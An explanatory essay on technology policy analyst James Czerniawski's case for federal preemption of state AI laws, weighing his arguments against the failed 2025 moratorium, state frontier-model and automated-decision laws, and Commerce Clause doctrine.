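# James Czerniawski on state AI laws and federal preemption

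## Who Czerniawski is and what the dispute is about

James Czerniawski, a technology policy analyst in Washington, D.C., wants Congress to pass one national law on artificial intelligence that would override state AI laws. He argues that separate state laws slow innovation and let a few large states set the rules for everyone else.

Congress has passed no general law on AI, and state legislatures have moved first. California and New York have put duties on the companies that build the most capable models, and Colorado has regulated the use of AI in decisions about people, such as hiring. Critics call the result a patchwork, meaning that many differing state AI laws apply to the same product at once. In 2025 some members of Congress proposed a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for a fixed period. The Senate struck it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1, as the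 Institute for Law & AI recounts. Czerniawski's main article on the subject responds to that defeat.

### Career and employer

Czerniawski became head of emerging technology policy at the Consumer Choice Center, a Washington advocacy group, on 1 July 2025. The group appointed him to cover AI governance, data privacy, surveillance, online content, antitrust, intellectual property and video games. He was previously a senior policy analyst for technology and innovation at Americans for Prosperity, a free-market campaign group. He has a bachelor's degree in economics and early American history from Purchase College and a master's in economics from George Mason University. His staff profile, the Consumer Choice Center's *James Czerniawski*, also lists a fellowship at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research institute at George Mason. His economics background shows in his case about AI,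 which concerns costs, incentives and competition far more than how the models work.

The Center describes itself as independent and nonpartisan, says it champions choice and innovation for consumers in over 100 countries, and invites sponsorship. It presses for looser rules on AI, although "consumer advocacy" usually suggests a group that wants stricter rules on products. Czerniawski himself has complained that too many consumer groups "take the default position of shutting down anything new." His colleagues share the view. Yaël Ossowski, the Center's deputy director, defended the moratorium in *A federal regulatory moratorium on state AI rules*, arguing that people in California, Vermont or Nebraska should not lose access to new products because their lawmakers are more nervous about AI than lawmakers elsewhere.

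### His writing on AI

Czerniawski has published little on state AI laws, and most of his position is in three short texts. The fullest is *An important new AI battle is just beginning*, an op-ed published in the Washington Examiner on 4 July 2025, during his first week at the Center. In it, he called the Senate's decision a mistake and asked Congress to replace the state laws with a federal one. The second is the Consumer Choice Center's *American AI Leadership Requires a National Framework*, a statement of 12 December 2025, the day after President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. There he objected to four politically similar states setting standards for all fifty. The third, the Consumer Choice Center's *Consumers win with White House's National AI Policy Framework*, dates from 2026, when the White House published an outline of the federal law it wanted. Czerniawski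 welcomed the outline and repeated that what California or New York does affects consumers everywhere.

Two years before the op-ed, Czerniawski was worried about a federal regulator. In July 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal competition and consumer protection law, subpoenaed OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The agency was investigating whether the company had harmed consumers through its privacy practices and through false information ChatGPT gave out about people. Czerniawski attacked the investigation in the New York Post on the weekend before 24 July, according to *ICYMI* (2023), a notice from Americans for Prosperity, his employer at the time.

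The Competitive Enterprise Institute, another free-market group, reposted the piece as *Cracking down on AI companies could rob America of economic growth*. In it, Czerniawski argued that collecting publicly available text from the internet is already legal, and that policing false statements means policing speech, which is not the FTC's job. He added that OpenAI already warns users that ChatGPT makes mistakes. He also argued that companies will innovate less if they cannot tell whether a regulator will suddenly reinterpret the law, which slows the country's growth and helps China.

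The point about speech is the weakest. Czerniawski wrote that the FTC "regulates competition," but the agency also polices unfair and deceptive practices, and it was acting in that role when it subpoenaed OpenAI. His closing figure doesn't help much either. He cited a forecast that AI would add $7 trillion to world output over a decade, but that is an estimate for AI as a whole, not of the loss one investigation would cause. The point about uncertainty is better, and he later used it against the states.

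In *What does the rise of Artificial Intelligence mean for how Americans learn*, an August 2023 newsletter for Americans for Prosperity, Czerniawski called instead for "a light touch approach" like the one the United States took to the web in the 2000s. He opposed requiring companies to get a license before they deploy AI. He thought the effect on jobs deserved a serious conversation, listed deepfakes and privacy among the concerns, and placed comparisons of AI with pandemics and nuclear war at the extreme end of the scale. That last judgment matters because California and New York have since written laws about catastrophic harm.

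He also argued in the newsletter that existing law already covers AI, citing a joint statement in which four federal agencies, including the FTC, said they would enforce it. So in August he offered the FTC's enforcement power as reassurance, though he had condemned the use of that power in July. The two positions are compatible if he accepts ordinary enforcement and objects only when an agency stretches the law, and he did write in the Post that agencies should enforce laws. But that distinction depends heavily on who decides what counts as stretching the law.

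He remained interested in the FTC after he changed jobs. When the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, he singled out its review of the FTC's rulemaking for praise in the Consumer Choice Center's *Trump AI plan unlocks consumer benefits for the next tech revolution*. In December he welcomed an executive order that, as he described it, enlisted the FTC to challenge state laws.

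So he objects to restrictive regulation, whether state or federal. In the Consumer Choice Center's *The CHAT Act*, he criticized a Senate bill on chatbots and children, partly because, he argued, mandatory age checks discourage anonymous speech. He accepts state laws he considers permissive. In the Center's *Married to the Wrong Idea*, a post against an Ohio bill that would bar AI systems from marrying people or owning property, he praised the "lighter-touch" frameworks of Utah, Texas, Montana, Wyoming and Florida and urged Ohio to adopt its own version of a Montana law on the "right to compute."

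This record affects how to read his argument about the patchwork. A strict national law would end the patchwork as well as a lenient one would, but he would plainly not want it. He also does not mind five states having five permissive frameworks, which are also a kind of patchwork. He could reasonably answer that permissive laws cost companies little to obey, so differences between them do no harm. But that answer makes the burden of the rules his main complaint and their number a secondary one.

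### Preemption and the Commerce Clause

The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law wherever Congress has the power to act. When federal law displaces state law in this way, lawyers call it preemption. In the AI debate, the word refers to the idea that Congress should override state laws with national standards (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

Congress can preempt state law by writing into a statute that no state may regulate a given subject. Courts can also find preemption that Congress did not spell out, either because a company cannot obey both laws at once or because the federal rules leave no room for state additions. Some federal statutes set minimum requirements and let states demand more, while others forbid states from going further. A statute can even bar state rules without supplying federal ones, as the moratorium would have done for a time. A president cannot preempt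 state law simply by giving orders to his own agencies. Czerniawski accepts this. He approved of the December 2025 order but called it "a bridge" and said lawmakers had to finish the job.

The Commerce Clause of the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade between the states. A service that a company in San Francisco sells over the internet to a customer in Ohio falls well within that power, so the dispute is mostly about whether Congress should preempt state AI laws, and how many of them. Czerniawski also relies on the interstate nature of AI when he writes in the Washington Examiner that it "flows seamlessly across state lines" and that federalism does not give the states carte blanche.

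He is right about that, but the point supports Congress's power to act and doesn't show that states overstep when Congress has done nothing. States routinely regulate goods and services from elsewhere to protect their own residents. The dormant Commerce Clause limits them. Under this doctrine, courts strike down state laws that discriminate against interstate trade or unduly burden it, even where Congress has not legislated. A law that treats local and outside companies alike usually survives unless its burden on trade clearly exceeds its local benefits. A company relying on this doctrine therefore has to challenge one law at a time in court, with uncertain prospects, so opponents of state AI laws have reason to prefer a federal statute.

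What a state law regulates also matters. Development rules govern how companies build, test and release AI models, while use rules govern how people and businesses apply AI, for example in hiring, elections or health care. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, similarly distinguishes "developers" such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic from "deployers," the businesses that use AI tools to deal with customers.

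A development rule applies before anyone has used the model. A company is unlikely to train one model for California and another for Texas, so the strictest state can in practice set the terms for all of them. A use rule can stay local. For example, an employer can change how it screens applicants in Denver without changing anything at its Dallas office. The case for a single national rule is therefore stronger for development than for use. Czerniawski does not distinguish between the two. In the op-ed he asks Congress to preempt "state AI model regulations," which sounds like development rules only. But the state bills he criticizes concern elections and discrimination, and the products he worries about include graphic design and food delivery apps. Those are mostly matters of use, so his proposal could be fairly narrow or very broad, depending on which part of the op-ed one follows.

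### Three state laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a development rule. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a similar bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but signed this one on 29 September 2025 (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). The law covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, which it identifies by a threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations used in training. A second threshold, $500 million in revenue, identifies the largest developers. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports a concern that companies will deliberately stay just below these thresholds.

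California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework on their websites explaining how they handle safety, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law. What to Know About SB53*. They must also implement procedures against catastrophic risk, publish transparency reports about their models and report critical safety incidents to the state, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). Lawfare reports that the law also protects whistleblowers and takes effect in January 2026. These requirements fall well short of the licensing that Czerniawski warned against in 2023.

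New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a tougher bill. In *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, Gounardes (2025) described it in June 2025 as requiring large developers to have a safety plan against widespread harm. In the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, opponents objected to annual independent audits, fines that rise with a company's spending on computing, and liability for what other people do with a model. Neither Czerniawski nor the Center signed that letter, so its objections are those of its signatories. Czerniawski's op-ed names New York and California but no bill from either state.

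Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing the entire text. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported, citing people who had seen her draft, that the replacement followed SB 53 almost word for word. She signed the Act on 19 December 2025 in return for amendments, which the state enacted in early 2026, according to MultiState's *AI Policy Overview New York*. As of December 2026, the amended Act is New York's law on frontier models, with duties close to California's. Tech:NYC (2025), which represents the city's technology industry, welcomed the alignment as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy." The alignment does reduce the patchwork, but it doesn't resolve the complaint that California writes the rules for other states, because California's text now governs in New York.

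Colorado's AI Act, SB 24-205, became law in May 2024 and combined rules on developing AI with rules on using it. It targeted algorithmic discrimination, which *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024) ties to unlawful results from the use of an AI system. A business that used a high-risk system to decide against someone had to give reasons, let the person correct the data and, where feasible, offer an appeal to a human. The Act gave individuals no right to sue, so only the state attorney general could enforce it, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains.

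On 21 August 2025, Czerniawski and some twenty others signed TechFreedom's *Please Pause and Improve Colorado's AI Law (SB 24-205)* (2025), asking the state to delay the law's start from February 2026 to August 2027. They accepted the aim of preventing unfair decisions but said that vague definitions would cover everyday, low-risk tools and overwhelm small companies with paperwork. The same month, legislators considered replacing the Act in a special session. In the Consumer Choice Center's *Colorado Risks Another Misstep on AI Rules*, Czerniawski called the effort rushed and "even more detrimental," and the Center recommended that a working group revise the rules before the next session.

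Something close to that happened. A working group drafted a narrower bill while a federal lawsuit challenged the Act on constitutional grounds. According to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), the suit led to a stay of enforcement only because the new bill was likely to supersede the Act. The stay therefore did not resolve whether the Act was constitutional. The Colorado General Assembly then passed SB 26-189, *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions*, which repeals and replaces the 2024 text.

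The new law mainly regulates how AI is used. LexBlog describes a shift from rules on how companies build, test and govern their systems to rules on disclosure, notice and consumer rights. People can see the personal data behind a decision, correct factual errors and ask for meaningful human review of an adverse result. Developers and deployers must keep records for three years, and companies get 60 days to cure a violation. Colorado gave up most of its development rules without a federal statute requiring it to, though a lawsuit was pending and the White House had issued a hostile executive order.

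## The case against many separate state laws

In his July 2025 op-ed, Czerniawski gives four reasons for overriding state AI laws: there are too many laws, they push companies to spend on lawyers instead of research, a few large states end up governing everyone else, and the lost time helps China. He spends only a few sentences on each. Allies and critics have supplied most of the evidence, and it supports some of his reasons much better than others.

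### The number of bills

Czerniawski wrote in the Washington Examiner that states had introduced over 1,000 AI bills, and in December the Consumer Choice Center put the total for 2025 at more than 1,100. The later figure matches MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), which reports 1,136 bills, up from 635 in 2024. But MultiState defines an AI bill broadly. Its total includes bills on study committees, budget items and self-driving cars, and it counts paired New York bills separately even though each pair can produce only one law. The total also includes two kinds of measures Czerniawski favors, "right to compute" bills and regulatory sandboxes, which let firms test products under supervision with some rules waived.

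Most bills also fail. Chelsea Canada of the National Conference of State Legislatures said states had introduced roughly 1,000 AI bills in 2025 and enacted about 100, as PYMNTS reported. Other counts differ, probably because groups define AI laws differently. MultiState found 136 new laws. Winters and Weiland (2025), in *Debunking The Deregulators*, found 219 in a Vanderbilt University database. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* counts 210 bills and 20 laws, but it covers only bills that could affect private-sector AI.

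Only 26 of the 136 laws MultiState counted put duties on private developers or deployers of AI. Sixty-five deal with deepfakes, meaning fabricated images or recordings of real people, and 19 bind only public bodies.

The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, published the fullest challenge to the word "patchwork". In *Patchwork or Consensus?*, Hayden (2026) used data from the National Conference of State Legislatures and MultiState to sort 276 AI-related state laws enacted between 2023 and 2025 by subject. The largest groups concerned government bodies (85 laws) and deepfakes (82). Only 33 laws, or 12%, contained rules specifically for developers or deployers, and those came from 12 states. Hayden concludes that the states broadly agree on what they want from AI law, including transparency, human control over important decisions, and liability for harm.

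The count is more persuasive than the claim of consensus. Two states can share a worry about chatbots and still write rules that no single product can satisfy together. Hayden grants that the laws differ in their definitions and language, but he did not test them for conflicts. He does not oppose preemption in principle and would accept a narrow federal law that leaves states free to protect children and consumers more strongly. He therefore shares part of Czerniawski's conclusion, though he rejects his description of the problem.

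State lawmakers introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, according to *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI* (Levy, 2026). Czerniawski could cite this increase in reply, but a count of bills doesn't show that laws conflict. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, estimated in *Mythbusting the supposed “1,000+ AI state bills that would hobble innovation”* that at most about 40 proposed bills a year matter for frontier development. He asked critics to name the contradictions between those bills, and Czerniawski doesn't name any.

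### Compliance costs and start-ups

Czerniawski predicts that AI firms will "staff up their legal departments instead of investing in R&D," but he gives no figure. In January 2026 he signed an open letter to Congress, Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026). The letter adds that consumers end up paying through higher prices and that small companies can't absorb the costs, but it gives no figure either.

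One national estimate comes from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. Crenshaw and Richards (2025) started from a think tank's projection that Colorado's 2024 AI law would reduce productivity in the state by 1%. They modeled the effect as if the law applied nationwide and estimated a loss of up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in output by 2030. The result depends on the 1% figure, which is a projection about a law that had not taken effect and that Colorado has since replaced. More fundamentally, the Chamber modeled a single set of rules across the whole country rather than a patchwork of state laws, so the estimated losses would be the same under a federal law with Colorado's text.

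California's official cost estimate for its rules on automated decisions is easier to check. Rinehart (2025) explains the arithmetic in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* The state's economists assumed that a business would need 240 to 360 hours of programming at $91.14 an hour, or $21,874 to $32,810 in the first year. Each later year would cost 15% to 30% of that. A separate risk assessment would take 120 hours at a blended wage of $56.40, adding $6,768.

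Rinehart thinks these figures are too low, partly because small firms would have to hire outside consultants at higher rates. He also asked three chatbots to estimate the hours as if they were compliance officers, and most of their answers were higher. That is weak evidence, and he calls all the estimates "heroic." But even the official numbers support Czerniawski's argument, because six to nine weeks of a programmer's time is a much larger burden for a company with five employees than for Google.

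Some other figures don't measure what people cite them for. Crenshaw and Richards report annual costs of nearly $16,000 for small California businesses, but that sum includes the cost of new privacy and cybersecurity requirements. ACT | The App Association (2025), which represents small developers, cites a finding that compliance makes up 17% of the cost of building a regulated AI system. That finding comes from an EU-funded study, not research on American state laws.

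There is better evidence that regulation hurts small firms more. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, cite a study of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, in which small companies' profits fell by 12% and large companies' by less than 5%. Both work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups, so they have an interest in the point, but the gap is large. The GDPR is a single law for the whole EU, so the study supports a complaint about heavy rules but provides little evidence about the effects of having many different ones.

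Czerniawski goes further and argues that Big Tech "stands to gain the most" from the patchwork, because it has the lawyers to cope. But a group of state legislators and the AI researcher Gary Marcus pointed to a Politico report that OpenAI, Meta, Google and IBM were all urging Washington to rein in state laws (Gonzalez, Hester and colleagues (2025), in *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*). That lobbying would be odd if the companies gained from the patchwork. Czerniawski has a fair reply that a rule can cost a large company money and still help it by hurting its smaller rivals more. But this supports only the weaker claim that Big Tech stands to lose the least.

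The start-up argument also fits some laws far better than others. The main duties in California's SB 53 apply only above its $500 million revenue threshold, and New York's amended RAISE Act is similar, so a new company with twenty employees would have few duties under either. Broad rules on how AI is used can affect much smaller companies. Illinois's HB 3773, on AI in employment decisions, applies to any employer with even one employee, according to the Cicero Institute's *AI Will Empower Small Business Owners, If We Let It* (2026).

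Czerniawski says state laws could hold back products such as food delivery apps. California's AB 578, passed in 2025, requires delivery platforms to let customers reach a person when the automated system can't solve their problem. Complying costs something, but it seems unlikely to stop anyone from building an app. Tennessee's SB 1493 would support his case much better. According to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by the start-up lobby Engine, it makes it a serious felony to knowingly train AI to simulate human conversation or provide emotional support. A small chatbot company would have good reason to worry about that, but Tennessee isn't one of the states Czerniawski complains about.

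Defenders of state laws reply that other industries manage under differing state rules. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) gives the examples of cars, toys, food and drugs. But Congress has overridden state rules in several industries to make them uniform, which weakens the comparison. Thierer (2025), a prominent advocate of preemption at the R Street Institute, lists airlines, railroads and medical devices.

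### Four states and the rest

In December the Center added that nearly a quarter of the year's bills came from New York, California, Colorado and Illinois. Relative to population, these four states proposed AI bills at about the same rate as the others, since they had 78.3 million of the country's 331.4 million residents in the 2020 census, or just under 24%. They introduced more bills per state, averaging up to about 69 each, based on a total of 1,100, against about 18 for each of the other forty-six.

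A state with twice as many people arguably doesn't need twice as many laws. But counting bills is a poor way to measure whether large states export their rules. Thierer told a House subcommittee in September 2025 that almost 50 AI measures were pending in California and more than 130 in New York. By that count, California accounted for only a small part of the total, though it has the most power to set national standards.

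MultiState's list of the 26 laws with duties for private companies would have better supported Czerniawski's complaint about four states. California passed eight of the laws, New York two, and Colorado and Illinois one each. Together, these states have 24% of the population but passed 12 of the 26 laws, or 46%. California also passed three of the four broad laws on developers. But his complaint holds only for California, since Texas alone passed as many of the 26 laws as New York, Colorado and Illinois combined.

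His critics also use a misleading number. Winters and Weiland, writing for the Consumer Federation of America, stress that 62% of the AI bills signed in 2025 came from states that Donald Trump won in 2024. Trump won 31 of the 50 states, which is also 62%, so Republican states passed about as many AI laws per state as Democratic ones.

### The Brussels effect

The Center likens the influence of large states to the "Brussels effect," by which EU rules spread abroad. A company that sells worldwide often finds it cheaper to follow the strictest large market's rules everywhere than to make a separate version for each market. Many companies applied the GDPR outside Europe for this reason. Ossowski, Czerniawski's colleague, calls the American version the "California Spillover Effect." Czerniawski speaks more generally of wanting the United States to offer an alternative to what he calls the EU's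 "overly cautious and stagnant posture."

The "California Effect" depends on a market too large for companies to abandon and a product too expensive to make in separate versions, and frontier models meet both conditions. Josephson (2024), a University of Chicago study of the possible effect in AI, noted that using different models in different places is expensive. But Josephson thought the effect was unlikely for rules based on computing power, because the public will to regulate seemed to be missing. California passed a law of this kind in 2025.

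Frazier (2025), a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, told the House subcommittee that laboratories can't afford 50 different training runs. A state's rules on training therefore affect the whole country. But SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish documents and report incidents. A user in Ohio gets the same model as before and can also read the company's safety framework. The original RAISE bill would have affected her more directly, because it banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of harm. Axios reported that Governor Hochul's rewrite removed that ban. How much a state's law affects people in other states therefore depends on what it requires, and Czerniawski doesn't examine the requirements of any particular law.

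### What the dormant Commerce Clause forbids

Czerniawski writes that California and New York "should not be able to export" their rules. That is an arguable policy position, but it overstates the constitutional limits on states, which can often do this.

Perault and Ramaswamy write that the dormant Commerce Clause forbids discrimination and undue burdens, and may also forbid a state to regulate trade that takes place wholly outside its borders. Some commentators think this last limit has become just one factor in the *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970) test, which weighs a law's burdens against its local benefits.

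The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in cruel confinement, wherever farmers raised them. Most of the affected farms were in other states, and producers argued that California was in effect regulating agriculture in the Midwest. The Supreme Court upheld the law. The law treated Californian and outside producers alike, and producers could change all their farms, keep a separate supply for California, or stop selling there. The cost of complying was not enough to make the law unconstitutional.

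This is why raising costs in other states is not enough to invalidate a state law. In a national market, many state laws change what companies do elsewhere, and a rule against all such effects would strike down much ordinary regulation. But the decision was not a complete defeat for challengers. Six justices wanted to keep the *Pike* test, and four of them, led by Chief Justice John Roberts, took the producers' burden more seriously, citing an estimated cost increase of 9.2%.

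Frazier argues that AI differs from pork because a farmer can raise some pigs for California and others for Texas, but a laboratory can't divide a training run that way. Perault and Ramaswamy add that developers of open models, which anyone can download, have no reliable way to keep those models out of a state. These are serious arguments against a law that dictates how companies train models, but they are much weaker against a duty to publish a safety plan, which requires no second model. LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, goes further and calls the Commerce Clause argument "legally meritless" for the laws that a draft of Trump's executive order singled out.

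The lawsuit against Colorado's 2024 law could have tested the question. The AI company xAI included a Commerce Clause claim, but the Justice Department argued equal protection when it joined the case, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. Colorado replaced the law before the court decided the Commerce Clause claim.

### China

Czerniawski warns that China is "nipping at the heels" of the United States. If China pulls ahead, he writes, a world that runs on Chinese AI will suffer economically and lose civil liberties. He offers no evidence that state laws have slowed American companies, such as a delayed model or an abandoned product. The worry about civil liberties is reasonable, given how the Chinese government treats speech, and it is a reason to care who leads in AI, but it doesn't show whether a California disclosure law affects who leads.

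Gonzalez and colleagues answer that China caught up with the United States even though it regulates AI more at the national level. They also expect the two countries' models to converge, because both use similar techniques and data, and they consider the cost of regulation trivial for companies worth a trillion dollars. They overstate China's progress, since the best Chinese models are still some months behind in late 2026. But that progress under China's own rules makes it hard to believe that modest regulation determines which country leads in AI.

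*America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China*, a 2026 Fortune commentary that supports preemption, concedes that Beijing's approach is hardly light but argues that Chinese companies benefit from having the same rules everywhere. This argument is better than Czerniawski's, but it supports a strict national law as much as a lenient one. Czerniawski wants a lenient one, so he would also have to show that light rules speed up development, and China is a poor example of that.

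### Are the state laws converging?

State laws on frontier models have become more alike since he wrote. New York copied most of California's text, and on 6 July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed a third law on the same pattern. The three laws have the same scope, definitions and core duties, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). Illinois also requires an independent audit, the only state to do so.

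A company that has written a safety framework for California can use much of it in New York and Illinois, which mostly answers Czerniawski's objection about cost. His fear about who governs is partly justified, since California wrote the model and the other two states are also on the Center's list of four. But Illinois's legislators chose to copy California, almost unanimously and with Republican votes. States often borrow from each other, and Czerniawski himself has urged Ohio to borrow from Montana.

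The Illinois audit gives Czerniawski a stronger objection. Each state that copies earlier laws can add a duty, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier companies to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are. If they do, one state could raise the standard but couldn't lower it alone. A Utah bill based on the California and New York laws stalled after the White House sent lawmakers a memo opposing it, Levy reports, but Utah's residents will probably still use models built to Illinois's standard.

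Chatbot laws show less sign of converging. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Oregon all passed restrictions in 2026. Connecticut lets companion chatbots talk to minors if they have safeguards against self-destructive behavior and tools for parents, while Tennessee threatens developers with prison for training some chatbots at all. On chatbots, then, a small company does face the conflicting demands that Czerniawski describes.

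## The 2025 moratorium and its removal by the Senate

In his op-ed, Czerniawski defends a "temporary pause" on state AI laws but doesn't describe its terms. Much of the dispute depends on those terms, which changed several times in seven weeks.

### What the House text would have done

House Republicans put the moratorium in *H.R. 1*, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which was President Trump's tax and spending bill. It would have barred states, cities and counties from enforcing, for ten years, any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. The bill defined an AI model as software that uses computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques to turn inputs into outputs. It defined an AI system as any tool, hardware or data system that runs even partly on AI, and an automated decision system as any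 process based on AI, statistics or data analysis that produces a score, classification or recommendation to replace or materially influence a human decision.

These definitions cover both development rules and use rules. Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, thought the last definition might even cover a city's data-based method for deciding which buildings to inspect first. Goodman (2025) also pointed out in *House Moratorium on State AI Laws is Over-Broad, Unproductive, and Likely Unconstitutional* that the text listed "documentation" among the requirements states could not impose, so it threatened transparency laws too.

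The moratorium would still have let states enforce provisions that carry a criminal penalty. House Republicans added this exemption late, and a committee spokesperson told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that it mattered for laws on child sexual abuse material. States could also have kept laws meant to make AI easier to deploy, so Montana's "right to compute" law, which Czerniawski admires, would probably have survived.

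Supporters said that general laws on fraud, discrimination and defective products would still have applied, because they don't single out AI. Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who championed the moratorium, made the same point about consumer protection laws to a House subcommittee. In *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, Frazier and Thierer (2025) pointed to a clause allowing requirements that a general law imposes equally on AI and on comparable systems without it. They added that courts might read any ambiguity in the states' favor.

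They were probably right about the outcome, but the bill was poorly drafted. Frazier and Thierer list the conditions as separate exceptions, while the bill joins them with "and." Read literally, the bill exempted only laws that met every condition, including that their primary purpose be to promote AI, and few consumer protection laws have that purpose. General laws would therefore have applied to AI only if courts agreed that they don't "regulate" it, and a company facing a fraud claim over its chatbot could have argued that they do.

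### From the House to the Senate floor

The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the provision on 14 May 2025 by 29 votes to 24, over united Democratic opposition, according to Inside Global Tech. The House passed the whole bill on 22 May by 215 to 214. We can infer little about members' views on AI from that one-vote margin, since taxes and spending got far more attention.

Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes, but the Byrd Rule excludes provisions that are mainly about something other than the budget. A ban on enforcing state laws is hard to present as a budget measure, so Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, turned it into a condition on federal money. States would have had to pause their AI laws to qualify for a share of $500 million in new funding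 under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, which pays for internet networks. Cochrane and Fitzhenry (2025) recount in *Senate's Rebranded AI Moratorium Is Fatally Flawed* that the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, cleared this version on 21 June.

Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, concluded that the condition's wording probably put all $42.45 billion of the program's money at risk and also let companies sue states to enforce the pause. Opponents quickly spread that figure, and the link to broadband "backfired," according to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025). Axios reported in *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) that some Republican senators objected to endangering popular grants, while others thought their own states had good AI laws.

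On 27 June, 17 Republican governors led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas asked congressional leaders to drop the provision. The signers listed in Axios' *Republican governors want state AI pause out of budget bill* (2025) include the governors of Utah, Montana and Wyoming, three of the five states whose lighter frameworks Czerniawski has praised.

Cruz then negotiated with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the provision's loudest Republican critic in the Senate. They agreed on five years instead of ten, with exceptions for laws protecting children and artists, among others. But the new text also barred states from placing an "undue" or "disproportionate" burden on AI systems. The consumer group Public Citizen argued in *Senators Should Not Fall for Deceptive AI Moratorium ‘Revision’* (2025) that this clause made the exceptions meaningless. That may be too strong, since a court would have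 had to decide which burdens were undue, but a state could not have counted on the exception to protect its child safety law.

Blackburn withdrew from the deal during the overnight session. Hendrix (2025) reports in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* that she said the language could still let Big Tech exploit children, creators and conservatives. Blackburn and Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, offered an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted it 99 to 1 shortly after 4 a.m. on 1 July, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting no. Trump signed the bill, without the moratorium, on 4 July.

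### What Czerniawski and the Center said

In a Washington Examiner op-ed published the same day, Czerniawski wrote that the idea was to "allow the maturation of AI technology" before a rush of state rules. This makes some sense, because lawmakers who regulate a fast-changing product early will often have to start again, as Colorado did. But the argument depends on how long the pause lasts, and he doesn't say whether he was defending ten years or five. The House version would have run until July 2035. Goodman, who opposed it, accepted that three years could be a plausible learning period.

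The governors objected to losing most of their power over AI for a decade. Czerniawski's reminder that states' rights are not "carte blanche" doesn't answer that objection, because they weren't claiming unlimited power.

He argued that removing the pause was a mistake politicians could make with little political risk, because nobody misses an invention that never appears. This is a fair point about incentives, but it applies equally to the other side, since nobody notices the fraud that a good rule prevented. The op-ed doesn't mention the size of the vote, the five-year deal or the broadband money.

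Ossowski announced the Center's support for the deal on 30 June, the day before Czerniawski started work there. In the Consumer Choice Center's press release, *Blackburn-Cruz ‘AI Moratorium’ compromise is a win for tech consumers*, Ossowski called a moratorium the best way to shield Americans from "over-the-top" rules in California and New York. But according to the same press release, the pause would bind states that wanted the new money. If so, California could have declined its share of the $500 million and kept its laws, which would have defeated the purpose Ossowski gave for the deal.

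In his earlier defense of the ten-year version of the moratorium, Ossowski wanted a pause first and a national framework "but only when we know how to do it." Czerniawski, writing after the moratorium had failed, asked Congress to set national standards without waiting.

### Preemption with nothing in its place

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called the ten-year moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" in a June 2025 New York Times op-ed. He considered its motives "understandable," as The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* reported. But he thought AI could change the world within two years and warned that a moratorium without a federal plan would leave the country with neither state action nor a national policy. The passage appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*. Anthropic builds frontier models and would have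 had fewer rules to follow under the moratorium, so Amodei can't easily be accused of self-interest.

Frazier and Thierer replied that existing laws would continue to protect people, and that Congress had preempted states before without writing new rules. Their examples included the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states from imposing certain taxes on internet access and online commerce. Goodman answered that this law covered only taxes and initially lasted three years.

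*AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) makes a similar point about airlines. In 1978 Congress barred states from regulating airlines' rates, routes and services while cutting back its own rules, but it left alone state laws on pilot licenses, damaged luggage and airport zoning. Bullock found no example of preemption nearly as broad as the moratorium's without extensive federal regulation alongside it. So the precedents support removing a narrow set of state rules without replacing them, but not doing so for a whole technology.

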